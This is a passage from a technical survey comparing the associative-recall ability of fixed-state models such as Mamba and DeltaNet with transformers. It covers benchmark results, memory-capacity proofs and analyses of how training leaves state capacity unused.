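| DROP | 19.7 | 22.0 | 67.8 | 57.5 |
| Natural Questions | 23.4 | 15.3 | 49.4 | 19.1 |
| SWDE | 54.8 | 29.6 | 65.6 | 36.1 |
| FDA | 52.7 | 9.5 | 70.2 | 10.5 |

Without the document, accuracy on such prompts was at most 7.2%, so neither model could have guessed many of these answers from the four words alone.

On DROP, the fixed-state model is ahead with the original prompt but 10 points behind when prompted with the words that precede the answer in the document. On the extraction tasks, the gap is wide with either prompt, probably because the original prompt already resembles the document. For example, an FDA prompt may end in "Measurand:", the same label that comes just before the answer in the document. So whether a benchmark reveals the recall gap depends partly on how closely its questions repeat the wording of the text, and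 benchmarks that paraphrase will tend to make the architectures look alike.

However, an exact cue does not guarantee success. On Natural Questions, it more than doubled the accuracy of softmax attention but raised that of Kimi Delta Attention by less than 4 points.

### Phone books and needles

Models of 340 million parameters are small, and larger models have both more memory and more training. Jelassi and colleagues compared the publicly available Pythia transformers and original Mamba models at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at a given size.

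In the main test, the prompt contained a made-up phone book with one name and number per line, then two example questions with answers, then a request for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer beat the largest Mamba, which was seven times its size. The result was similar when the models had to copy passages of web text after seeing each one twice. Shuffling the words hurt both families, but it hurt Mamba more, and the largest Mamba then failed on every passage of 300 tokens. Ordinary word order evidently helps a model fill in what it hasn't stored.

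Jelassi and colleagues also tried a more natural task, reading comprehension on SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia paragraphs. The two 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but on longer ones Mamba's score fell while the transformer's stayed about the same. This is weaker evidence than the phone-book test because it used only 50 questions for each range of lengths.

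Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) made the most carefully matched large comparison in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained 8-billion-parameter transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 models on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, then another transformer and Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion. After the longer training, Mamba-2 averaged 70.6% on five standard benchmarks of common sense and science knowledge, compared with 68.1% for the transformer.

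The phone book task again produced a different ranking. The transformer was almost perfect up to its training length of 4,096 tokens. After 1.1 trillion training tokens, Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, and tripling the training data only raised Mamba-2's limit to about 1,000. The wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call fuzzy memory. This resembles the gradual interference seen in the synthetic tests more than a complete loss of the entry.

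Extra training repaired another weakness, on MMLU, an exam with four answer options marked A to D. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29% when given five worked examples, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the transformer scored 46%. Yet the two were only a point apart when the researchers left out the options and compared the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer. Mamba-2 had learned about as much as the transformer but had trouble linking an answer to its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap on the lettered version shrank from 17 points to 1.4. An early gap on a benchmark is therefore not always due to a lasting limit of the architecture.

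RULER, a set of artificial long-text tests, measures recall in more detail. Most of its tasks hide a "needle" in a long text, such as a sentence that assigns a number to a word, and the model must then report the number. Waleffe and colleagues ran 400 examples of each task, each 4,096 tokens long, on the models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

| Task | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One number in repetitive filler | 100 | 100 |
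| One number in ordinary prose | 100 | 98 |
| One long identifier in ordinary prose | 75.3 | 83 |
| The right needle among a few others | 99.5 | 40.3 |
| The right needle in a text made only of needles | 94 | 13.8 |
| The same, with long identifiers | 58 | 5.5 |
| Several values for one key | 96.6 | 35 |
| Several keys in one question | 95.1 | 49.1 |
| Following chains of variable assignments | 79.2 | 76.5 |
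| Naming the most common words | 36.4 | 32.9 |
| Naming keywords that occur often | 76.3 | 76.6 |

Mamba-2 matches the transformer when a single item stands out from the rest of the text, and beats it on long identifiers. It falls far behind when the text contains many similar items. Length alone can't explain these failures, because the text is equally long in every row. Mamba-2 is again close to the transformer on the last three tasks, which require following or aggregating information across the text.

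### Newer models and the single needle

Fixed-state models have improved since 2024. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its new design with Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and a transformer. All four models have about 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, in contexts of about 2,000 tokens. In the table, higher scores are better except for perplexity. The "standard average" covers seven benchmarks that don't depend on long texts.

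| Model | Perplexity | Standard average | SWDE | FDA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 | 67.5 | 46.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8 | 32.7 | 28.3 | 63.5 | 40.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 64.3 | 39.1 |
| Mamba-3 | 10.35 | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 64.5 | 40.1 |

The transformer scored 3 to 8 points higher on the two question-answering tasks and 16 to 35 points higher on extraction. A variant of Mamba-3 that does more computation on a state of the same size raised the SWDE score to 36.3 and the FDA score to 29.3, both still well below the transformer's. This variant had the best perplexity of all the models, at 10.24.

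On single-needle tests, the newer models come much closer to the transformer. When the text was as long as the training contexts and the needle was a number in ordinary prose, the transformer found it every time, Mamba-3 95% of the time and Mamba-2 54%. At twice that length, the transformer scored zero on all three single-needle tasks, while Mamba-3 scored between 34% and 88%. The transformer's cache still contained the needle, so storage wasn't the problem. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the transformer's position encoding, RoPE, may be to blame. RoPE also did badly on long strings in the copying experiments.

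Success on single-needle tests is nevertheless weak evidence that the recall gap has closed. Even Mamba-2 solved most of these tests in 2024, while failing at phone-book lookup and retrieval from crowded texts.

### Does equal perplexity mean equal ability?

One might object that all these tests are contrived. Developers train language models to predict text, so a fixed-state model with the same average perplexity as a transformer should be as good a language model. Its recall failures would then matter only in artificial tasks such as phone-book lookup.

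This argument is weakened because average loss can hide a recall gap. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample, AR hits make up 1.7% of the tokens. If a model's loss is 0.22 nats higher on each of them, its average loss rises by only 0.004 nats. That would raise a transformer's perplexity from 10.51 to 10.55. A tiny advantage on the other 98.3% of tokens would cancel this increase.

Kimi Delta Attention, for example, was 0.12 nats worse than softmax attention on AR hits and 0.02 nats better elsewhere, so its loss over the whole sample was lower despite its weaker recall. In the Mamba-3 comparison, the transformer has the worst perplexity of the four models but the best extraction scores, while Mamba-3 has the best perplexity but the worst extraction scores. Jelassi and colleagues found the same mismatch between perplexity and phone-book lookup.

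Average perplexity is less informative about recall than it used to be. In *Zoology*, the recall deficit was large enough to account for most of the gap in average perplexity, but this is no longer true of newer models. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiment, DeltaNet still has a slightly higher average loss than softmax attention, but by their figures AR hits account for only about 7% of that difference. Finding out whether a model can recall now requires measuring recall directly.

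The objection holds for educational web pages, where exact long-distance recall is seldom decisive and models that lack it can predict the text just as well. But people also use language models to pull figures out of contracts, quote from reports and edit long programs. In those uses, a few recalled tokens often determine whether the whole answer is right. For example, a phone number with one wrong digit is useless even if the model predicted the words around it well.

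### Where fixed-state models keep up

Some tasks show no gap even though they depend heavily on the context. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch to infer a rule from examples. Each input contains pairs $(x_1, f(x_1)), (x_2, f(x_2)), \dots$ followed by a new $x$, and the model has to predict $f(x)$. The function $f$ changes with every input, so the model can't store it in its weights.

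Mamba matched the transformer when $f$ was a linear function, a linear function of only a few inputs, or a small neural network. It did somewhat worse than the transformer on decision trees and better on a version of linear regression where 90% of the examples were dummies. In sparse parity, each $x$ has ten entries of +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two of them, always in the same hidden positions. Mamba learned this task, while the transformer did no better than guessing.

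In the same set of experiments, Park and colleagues also built a version of MQAR with 32 pairs in which the keys and values were random vectors of 20 numbers. The transformer could retrieve the right vector, but Mamba struggled, as it usually does with recall.

The mathematics of linear regression suggests why these tasks come out so differently. To find the weights $w$ of a linear function by least squares, one can compute

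$$\hat{w} = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i$$

where $y_i$ is the answer in example $i$. Both sums have a fixed size, and each new example simply adds to them, much as linear attention adds to its state. With 20 inputs they contain 230 distinct numbers, whether there are 41 examples, as in this experiment, or a million. After updating the sums, a model can discard the example. Parity needs even less: ten entries give only 45 possible pairs of positions, so it is enough to keep track of which pairs still fit the examples. Mamba may not compute its answers in exactly this way, but a short summary that loses nothing relevant does exist.

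Random pairs can't be summarized this way. The 32 keys and values contain 1,280 unrelated numbers, the query may require any of the values, and knowing 31 pairs doesn't help predict the last. The transformer's failure at parity must have a different cause. Its cache held every example, but it didn't learn to use that information.

Other work supports the finding that learning from examples doesn't always require attention. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, report that Mamba closely matches transformers on simple functions and some language tasks. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) proves that a simplified Mamba needs about as many in-context examples as a softmax transformer to learn a function that depends on the input through a single direction.

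The results from large models follow much the same pattern. The recall gap is smaller for common-sense questions, frequent words and single-needle tests, where a model has little to store or one item stands out. It is larger for phone books, form fields and crowded needle tests, which present many interchangeable items and identify the one needed only at the end. The gap widens further when the answer must be exact and the item is far back in the input.

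### When the question comes first

If the amount of material were the whole explanation, a fixed-state model should do well whenever the query comes before the material, as the small Mamba models trained only on query-first lookup did.

*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) repeated such experiments with models of 150 to 160 million parameters, also trained from scratch on synthetic sequences. When the query came at the end, Mamba and Mamba-2 needed far more training examples than a transformer with RoPE. When the query came first, Mamba-2 generalized better to sequences longer than those in training. But if the query pattern occurred several times with different continuations, Mamba-2 produced one from the last part of the sequence more than 80% of the time, while the transformer showed no such bias.

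In another of their tasks, the model had to give the position of a given token in a sequence of 200. The RoPE transformer learned this from about 7 million examples. Mamba and Mamba-2 didn't reach 95% accuracy within 20 million examples, even with a larger state. They learned the positions at the beginning and end of the sequence early and the middle ones slowly. Attention alone didn't always reduce the number of examples needed in these experiments. In the lookup task with the query at the end, a transformer without position encoding needed about as many examples as the Mamba models.

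Large pretrained models benefit less from an early question than small specialist models do. Waleffe and colleagues gave their 8-billion-parameter models the name to look up before the phone book, so the models only had to retain one number. Mamba and Mamba-2 did better than when the name came at the end, but their accuracy still declined well before 4,096 tokens, and the transformer stayed ahead.

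In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) added a single word to this test, a marker directly before the entry the model would need. The marker more than doubled the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on long phone books. Since the size of the state and the length of the phone number hadn't changed, part of the original failure must have come from the model not recognising the right entry as it read.

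## The memory-capacity argument

A common explanation for the recall gap is that fixed-state models run out of memory. The argument has three premises:

1. To recall any one of $n$ arbitrary items, a model needs memory that grows with $n$.
2. A fixed-state model's memory does not grow.
3. An attention layer's memory does grow, by a key and a value for every token.

The first two premises imply that every fixed-state model fails once $n$ is large enough. The third explains why attention can avoid this. Premises 2 and 3 are true by definition, so only premise 1 needs a proof, which is short. It is less clear how much of the observed gap the argument explains, because failure may become certain only with far more items than ordinary texts contain.

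### Counting states

Suppose a text lists $n$ items in order, and each item can be any of $V$ tokens, so there are $V^n$ possible lists. A model reads the list and then gets a question about one position. If the model's state has $B$ bits, it can take at most $2^B$ values.

When $V^n$ is larger than $2^B$, at least two different lists must leave the model in the same state. Those lists differ in at least one position. If the question is about that position, the model has the same state and the same question in both cases, so it gives the same answer, and for at least one of the lists that answer is wrong. A model that never fails therefore needs

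$$B \ge n \log_2 V$$

An 8-bit state, for example, has 256 possible values, so it can distinguish all 100 lists of two decimal digits but not all 1,000 lists of three.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model updates its state or how much computation it does, so it covers LSTMs, Mamba, DeltaNet and any future fixed-state design. Extra parameters don't remove the limit either, because training sets their values before the model receives the text.

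The proof assumes that the items are arbitrary, that the question comes after the list, and that the model cannot go back to the text. If the question came first, the model would only have to hold the question and one answer. If the items followed a pattern, the model would have fewer lists to distinguish.

Zhan and colleagues apply the same count to joint recall, where the correct value depends on both a context and a key. With 20 contexts and 50 keys, the state must have room for 1,000 values, although the text uses only 70 different contexts and keys.

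### Copying: a limit and a construction

The counting proof shows only that some list must fail. For copying, Jelassi and colleagues prove that nearly all strings fail once the state is too small. If a string consists of $L$ random tokens, the chance that a fixed-state model copies it without error is at most

$$\frac{2^B}{V^L}$$

Once the model has read the string and the marker for starting the copy, its only further input is its own output. The state at that moment therefore determines the entire output string, so a model with $2^B$ states can correctly copy at most $2^B$ of the $V^L$ possible strings.

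Each bit missing from the state halves the best possible success rate, so a state that is 10 bits too small can succeed in at most 1 of 1,024 attempts. Ten bits is less than it takes to specify one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, so a model in this position might still get all but one token right every time.

Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that copies very long strings by looking up the last few tokens it has written. The trained transformers in their experiments work in much the same way.

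The first layer builds the cue by joining the vectors of the last $n$ tokens into one long vector. It has heads that average the last few tokens equally and ignore everything earlier. The layer recovers individual tokens by subtracting multiples of these averages. For example, three times the average of the last three tokens minus twice the average of the last two is the vector of the token two places back. At each position, the key encodes the $n$ preceding tokens, and the value is the token at that position. The query encodes the $n$ most recent tokens.

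The second layer searches the whole string for a key that matches the query. An exact match scores $n$, and every other key scores lower by at least a fixed margin. The construction multiplies all scores by a factor large enough that the softmax puts almost all its weight on the match. The model then outputs the matching value and repeats the procedure. It uses separate position markers for the first $n$ tokens of the copy, when the cue is still incomplete.

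This method can fail only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the string. For random strings, the probability of this is below $L^2 V^{-n}$. With 26 letters and a five-letter cue, it is under 0.8% for a string of 300 letters. Doubling the cue to ten letters, which roughly doubles the width of the model, keeps the probability under 0.8% for a string of a million letters, more than 3,000 times as long. In general, the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

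Premise 3 therefore doesn't give any single transformer of fixed width unlimited recall. With a five-letter cue, a random string is more likely than not to contain a repeated five-letter run once it is about 4,000 letters long. With a ten-letter cue, the corresponding length is about 14 million letters. A transformer's limit grows exponentially with its width, while a recurrent model's limit grows only in proportion to the number of bits in its state.

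### When the model has to recall only one item

Copying is an extreme case because the model must reproduce its entire input. A typical question asks for only one item, and users may tolerate an occasional mistake. Results from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem together, show that memory must grow with input length even in this easier case.

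In the relevant problem, Alice has a string of $N$ bits, and Bob wants to know the bit at position $i$. Alice doesn't know $i$ and may send Bob only one message. An established theorem shows that her message must have a length proportional to $N$, even if Bob needs to be right only two thirds of the time.

*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2024), the paper that introduced Based, turns this into a theorem about recall. Alice writes her string as key–value pairs, with each position as a key and its bit as the value. She runs the model on these pairs and sends Bob the resulting state. Bob continues the run with $i$ as the query and reads off the answer. The state is the message, so if it were too small, Alice and Bob would have succeeded with fewer bits than the original theorem allows.

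Tolerating errors reduces the memory required, but the requirement still grows with the number of facts. If one-bit values must be recalled correctly two thirds of the time, a standard entropy calculation gives a minimum of about 0.08 bits per fact. A thousand such facts then need at least 82 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for perfect recall.

Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, use a similar argument for a task they call index lookup. The model reads $N$ symbols and then a position, and must output the symbol at that position. A recurrent model whose state has $m$ numbers of $p$ bits each needs $m \ge N/p$ to do this. The bound holds for any update rule, even one that changes from step to step.

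A transformer with one layer can do the same task with a width proportional to the logarithm of $N$. Its construction gives each position its own vector, chosen so that any vector's dot product with itself is at least 3/4 and its dot product with any other is at most 1/4. Such nearly orthogonal vectors are plentiful, even in a space of modest dimension. The query is the vector for the requested position, multiplied by a factor $\eta$. The right position then gets a share of the attention of at least

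$$\frac{1}{1 + N e^{-\eta/2}}$$

To give the right position three quarters of the weight, $\eta$ must be about 16 for 1,000 tokens and about 30 for a million. The next step in the layer can then identify the symbol. The exponential in the softmax lets a small increase in $\eta$ make up for a very large increase in the number of wrong positions. Linear attention has no exponential, and the lower bound for recurrent models applies to it.

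Bhattamishra and colleagues extend both results to inexact cues. In their nearest-neighbour task, the model must find the stored vector most similar to the query and return its label. MQAR is a special case in which the query and the key are identical. A recurrent model needs at least $N/2p$ numbers in its state, while a two-layer transformer again needs only logarithmic width if the best match is more similar to the query than the others by a clear margin.

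Recurrent models have the advantage on some other tasks. For example, a recurrent network of constant size can check whether brackets match in a text with two kinds of bracket nested at most two deep. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer must grow almost in proportion to the length of the text to do this, although a two-layer transformer does not need to grow this fast. A bracket checker has to remember only the few brackets still open, so a growing record of the text gives it little benefit.

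### Reasoning step by step

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a method known as chain of thought. This might seem to get around the memory limit, since the written steps don't have to fit in the model's state. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* counts these steps as additional memory when the model can reread them later.

A transformer can reread its notes because attention covers the model's own output as well as the original text, whereas a recurrent model has to pass every token it writes through the same fixed-size state. Once a recurrent model has finished reading the text, its notes can only contain information that the state still holds, so writing more can't recover a detail the state has lost, such as Maya's notebook.

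*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that any recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than the text cannot solve associative recall, even with chain of thought. Under a mild assumption from complexity theory, chain of thought does let such a model solve some other problems that it otherwise could not.

The same limit affects tasks that don't look like recall. One example is deciding whether a network is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no loops, from a list of its connections. The model isn't asked to recall any particular connection, but it needs information about the earlier ones because a later one may close a loop with them. Wen and colleagues prove that recurrent models cannot solve this task in general and that transformers can.

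They describe two remedies. One is to let the recurrent model call a search function that finds passages in the text matching a given pattern. The other is to add a single transformer layer after the recurrent ones. With chain of thought, either remedy gives the model enough power to solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The first is especially relevant to whether recall needs attention, because the search function is an ordinary program that gives the model access to the complete text without any softmax.

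Wen and colleagues trained Mamba models and transformers with 0.5 to 2 million parameters on the tree problem, using graphs of 16, 32 and 64 nodes. Neither type solved the task without intermediate steps. With intermediate steps, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew. All the models were almost perfect with retrieval.

They describe Mamba's decline as consistent with their theory, but the theory doesn't really explain the decline at these sizes. There are $64^{62}$ different trees on 64 labelled nodes, so specifying one takes 372 bits, which would fit into 24 numbers of 16 bits. Mamba must have had trouble for some reason other than a strict lack of space.

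### How high the ceiling is

The Gated DeltaNet layer described earlier, with about 1 MiB of memory, holds 552,960 numbers of 16 bits each. That is about 8.8 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. By the counting bound, this one layer could in principle store

$$\frac{552{,}960 \times 16}{16.6} \approx 530{,}000$$

random tokens, enough to fill a book of well over a thousand pages. A random text of about 32,000 tokens would use only 6% of the state, and a model has many such layers.

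The ceiling is different for other kinds of material:

| Material | Bits per item | Items that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 16.6 | 530,000 |
| Ten-digit phone numbers in a fixed order | 33.2 | 270,000 |
| The same, each with one of a million possible names | 53.2 | 170,000 |
| Tokens of web text, at a perplexity of 10.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 million |

The last row uses the fact that predictable text can be compressed. With ideal coding, a model with a perplexity of 10.5 could store the exact text in about $\log_2 10.5 \approx 3.4$ bits per token, if the same model were available to decode it.

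By comparison, the phone-book tests in which Mamba-2 made mistakes were only 500 to 1,000 tokens long. Jelassi and colleagues also note that their own theorem takes effect only on very long inputs, because a state of just 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that for a state of 128 numbers with 64 bits each, their bound applies only beyond 8,000 tokens.

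No real layer comes near this ceiling. Reaching it would require a code that uses every bit to store information, an update rule that can add each new token to the code, and a readout that can recover any item from it. Linear attention only adds products of vectors and reads them with a dot product, so a useful estimate has to account for these simpler operations.

### A tighter law for Mamba

Koren and colleagues give such an estimate for a compressed version of their simplified Mamba layer, where tokens have random vectors that are only nearly orthogonal.

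In this version, each value is a vector of $D$ numbers and each key is a vector of $N$ numbers, so the state has $N \times D$ numbers. When a query arrives, the layer uses the state to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary and returns the token with the highest score.

The fact with the matching key adds about 1 to the score of the right token. But every other fact also affects the scores slightly. Two random keys typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and two random values by about $1/\sqrt{D}$, so each irrelevant fact changes a score by about $1/\sqrt{ND}$. Some of these changes are positive and others negative. With $N_f$ facts in the state, they partly cancel, leaving noise with a typical size of

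$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{N_f}{ND}}$$

The right token has to beat every other token in the vocabulary, so what matters is the largest of about $V$ noise values. For normally distributed noise, that is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln V}$. Recall becomes reliable when the signal of 1 is well above this level, which requires $ND$ to be comfortably larger than $2 N_f \ln V$. When there are many facts, the probability of a correct answer to one query at the end of the text is approximately

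$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The size of the vocabulary matters much less than the number of facts. Going from a vocabulary of 1,000 to one of a million only doubles the requirement.

This law describes typical texts. In the worst case, the small errors add up instead of cancelling. For this construction to guarantee recall on every possible text, $ND$ would have to grow with the square of the number of facts.

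Applying the formula to a layer with $ND$ = 552,960 and a vocabulary of 100,000 gives about 10,000 facts at 99% accuracy, or around 50 numbers per fact. The counting bound requires only about one 16-bit number per fact, since the value is a token of 16.6 bits. Koren and colleagues prove that any fixed-state model needs memory proportional to $N_f \log V$, so no such model can improve on this rate of growth. The formula has the same rate of growth but requires about 50 times as much memory as the counting bound, and this difference matters when choosing the size of a state. The estimate roughly agrees with the MQAR tests described earlier, in which trained linear-attention layers approached one pair per 32 numbers.

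To check the law, Koren and colleagues trained single-layer models with many combinations of $N$ and $D$. They trained each combination from several random starting points and kept the best result, to measure what a layer of that size can do rather than what training usually achieves. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 16 facts, the accuracies closely followed the curve predicted by a version of the formula corrected for small numbers of facts. Layers with different shapes but the same predicted noise level had about the same accuracy. Further tests with vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and contexts of up to 4,000 also agreed with the law.

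The researchers also tested whether trained models store facts in the way the theory assumes. The numbers in the state look random, but projecting them back onto the vocabulary produced a recognisable table of which key went with which value. This is fairly strong evidence for the mechanism, whereas the law might have fitted the accuracies for some other reason.

The complete Mamba layer, with its gates and nonlinear steps, followed a curve of the same shape, but Koren and colleagues had to fit one constant to the data, and the fitted value implies roughly twice the simplified layer's capacity. In the simplified models, several layers together behaved like one layer with a larger state, so four layers with key size 16 recalled about as well as one with key size 64.

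The evidence from language models is weaker. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall declined as the number of facts rose, and the model with the largest state retained the most. These results fit the direction the law predicts, but they don't test the formula. The formula also doesn't account for how much a language model has to store besides the facts it is later asked about.

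### The same bound applies to the KV cache

Premise 1 holds for attention as well. Simran Arora and colleagues' theorem applies to any model that reads its input in order, and in a transformer, the KV cache is the message from Alice to Bob. A transformer that can recall any of $N$ arbitrary items therefore needs memory proportional to $N$. Better compression can reduce the memory per token, but a transformer with a constant-size cache cannot recall everything.

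Jelassi and colleagues' copying transformer comes close to this minimum. Its total memory is proportional to the length of the string, apart from logarithmic factors, so no other design could use much less as strings get longer. In that sense, the task requires a cache that grows with the text, as attention's does.

Real caches are nevertheless far larger than the bound requires. Full multi-head attention in the earlier comparison stores 8,192 numbers per token in each layer, or about 131,000 bits, which is nearly 8,000 times the 16.6 bits needed to identify the token. Sharing keys and values between heads reduces the cache to a quarter of its size, still about 2,000 times the minimum.

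The smallest exact record is the text itself. A list of 32,768 token numbers takes about 70 kilobytes, compared with 512 MiB for the cache of a single full attention layer. A program could keep only this list and recompute the keys and values as needed, but it would then have to process the whole text again for each new token. The cache therefore mostly saves computation. The lower bound is a poor guide to how much memory a model needs if it also has to answer quickly.

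Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unfair to compare a transformer that has access to $N$ stored vectors with a recurrent model that has one fixed state. They reply that researchers usually compare models with the same number of parameters, and on that basis the transformer can do something the recurrent model can't. But when the models have equal memory, the proofs no longer show an advantage for the transformer, because both kinds of model need at least $n \log_2 V$ bits to recall $n$ arbitrary tokens.

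### Memory that grows and memory a query can reach

The proofs rule out unlimited recall with constant memory. They don't show that recall requires attention, because a model's memory can grow without attention.

Sliding-window attention has constant memory, so the proofs apply to it as they do to Mamba. They also apply to any method that keeps the cache at a fixed size by deleting old entries. Such methods may work well when they can predict which tokens will be useful, but not when the question could be about any token in the context.

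Conversely, a model whose memory grows can still recall badly. Simran Arora and colleagues count the memory of Hyena, a gated convolution, as growing in proportion to the text, as a KV cache does, but Hyena scored lower on MQAR than Mamba did with the same memory size. Within each of the six types of model in this experiment, a larger memory almost always improved accuracy, but models of different types with equal memory had very different scores.

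Another theorem in the same paper explains part of Hyena's difficulty by a limit that does not depend on memory size. Each layer of a gated convolution with fixed filters can multiply two quantities that depend on the input, so $\ell$ layers can compute polynomials of degree at most $2^\ell$. If each token is a compact code of $d$ bits, checking that two codes are identical requires a polynomial of degree $2d$. The model therefore needs at least $\log_2 2d$ layers, or five for a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention needs only a fixed number of layers, regardless of vocabulary size.

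Zhan and colleagues show that a query must also be able to reach the right part of the memory. They consider a state-space layer followed by sparse attention, in which each query can attend to only $k$ earlier positions. If those positions are fixed in advance, the state must still grow in proportion to $n/k$ to solve joint recall with $n$ entries. Any entry could be queried, so the $k$ states at those positions must together hold all $n$ entries.

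The memory requirement drops sharply if the content of the query determines where the model searches. Zhan and colleagues prove this for locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar queries and keys so that the model only has to search one group for each query. The state then only needs to grow with the logarithm of $n$, and computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. A growing record with an efficient way to find the right entry is therefore enough, without comparing the query with every earlier token.

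A fixed-size state can also avoid the limit if it is large enough for the longest text the model will ever receive. A million random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contain 16.6 million bits, about the capacity of two of the Gated DeltaNet layers described above. Developers always set some maximum length, so users may never reach the $n$ at which a model must fail. But by Koren and colleagues' law, a practical state would need to be much larger than the minimum needed to store the text, and at some size it would lose its advantage over a cache. That size depends on the task and the design, and the impossibility proofs don't determine it.

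### Failures below the ceiling

In most of the experiments, fixed-state models fail on texts that would easily fit into their state, so the capacity theorems cannot explain the failures.

In their own tests of index lookup, for example, Bhattamishra and colleagues used sequences of 20 to 400 symbols from an alphabet of 64. One-layer transformers with a width of 64 reached almost perfect accuracy within a few thousand training steps. The LSTMs, state-space models and linear-attention models had up to six layers and widths or states of up to 256, but their accuracy fell on sequences longer than 100 symbols, even with ten times as much training. A sequence of 200 symbols contains 1,200 bits, and even a single state of 256 numbers can hold more than three times that at 16 bits per number.

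The copying experiments described earlier are another example. Jelassi and colleagues add in a blog post that Mamba learned far more slowly than the transformer even after they enlarged Mamba's state to hold the whole string.

The constructions for transformers have a similar limitation, since a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. RoPE transformers, for example, perform badly on long strings. For both kinds of model, what an architecture can represent is a poor guide to what it will learn from a given amount of data.

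## Capacity that training leaves unused

Fixed-state models often fail on texts that would easily fit into their state, so Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small models only on recall to measure how much a state of a given size can hold in practice. They then compared that capacity with what language models of the same design learn from ordinary text.

### How much a trained layer holds

With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, their linear-attention and DeltaNet models recalled about one key–value pair for every 32 entries in the state, whether the state had 256, 1,024 or 4,096 entries. To check that state size was responsible, they held it fixed and varied the rest of the linear-attention model, from 0.27 to 4.4 million parameters and from 1 to 16 heads. Most versions still recalled about the same number of pairs, so adding parameters did not make up for a small state. With a vocabulary four times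 as large, each pair needed 36 entries, about what the logarithmic term in Koren and colleagues' law would suggest.

Each layer of Lindqvist and Orvieto's 340-million-parameter language models has a state of 131,072 entries, which should hold about 3,600 pairs at this rate. They tested the prediction by training single layers of that size on lists that gradually grew to 4,096 pairs, in a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of the pairs and linear attention recalled 3,018.

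This is still far below the counting ceiling. At 16 bits per entry, the state has room for 2.1 million bits, while the whole list contains only about 70,000 bits if half the vocabulary serves as keys and half as values. But better training probably can't make use of much of the remaining 97%, because under Koren and colleagues' law, storing each fact this way already takes tens of entries. A more useful benchmark for a language model is what the same layer can do after training on recall alone.

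Some small models use far less memory than they have, even when they are trained on recall. In *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), Gated Linear Attention reliably recalled nine pairs, plain linear attention three and Mamba only one. A Mamba with four times as many state entries per channel also failed at two pairs, which suggests that memory size was not the obstacle.

### Gates that erase too much

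Copying gave a similar ratio, about one token per 30 state entries. Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained six kinds of layer, all with 131,072 state entries, to copy 4,096 random tokens from a 32,000-token vocabulary.

| Layer | Tokens copied correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3,743 | 91.4% |
| DeltaNet | 3,701 | 90.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3,605 | 88.0% |
| Gated Linear Attention, one gate per head | 3,428 | 83.7% |
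| Gated Linear Attention, one gate per key channel | 2,738 | 66.8% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,988 | 48.5% |

The two weakest layers have a separate forget gate for each of the 128 key channels in a head. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how fast each channel loses its content. In the channel-gated version of Gated Linear Attention, 31% of the channels lost more than half their content with every new token, and in Kimi Delta Attention 44% did. Training had in effect switched off this part of the memory. Nearly all the other channels kept at least 95.8% of their content over the whole passage.

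The size of the loss fits this explanation well. One layer had about 70% of its channels left and copied 73% as many tokens as the corresponding layer without gates. The other had about 56% left and copied 54% as many. Forcing the gates to stay open after training didn't repair the layers. Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy fell from 48.5% to 0.4%, presumably because its other weights had adapted to the erasing. Lindqvist and Orvieto examined only one trained model of each kind, so the percentages may vary between runs.

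Kimi Delta Attention was nevertheless the best of the four fixed-state language models on the text benchmarks overall. The amount a layer can learn to store when trained on copying is therefore a poor guide to how well a language model built with it will perform.

### Copying after ordinary training

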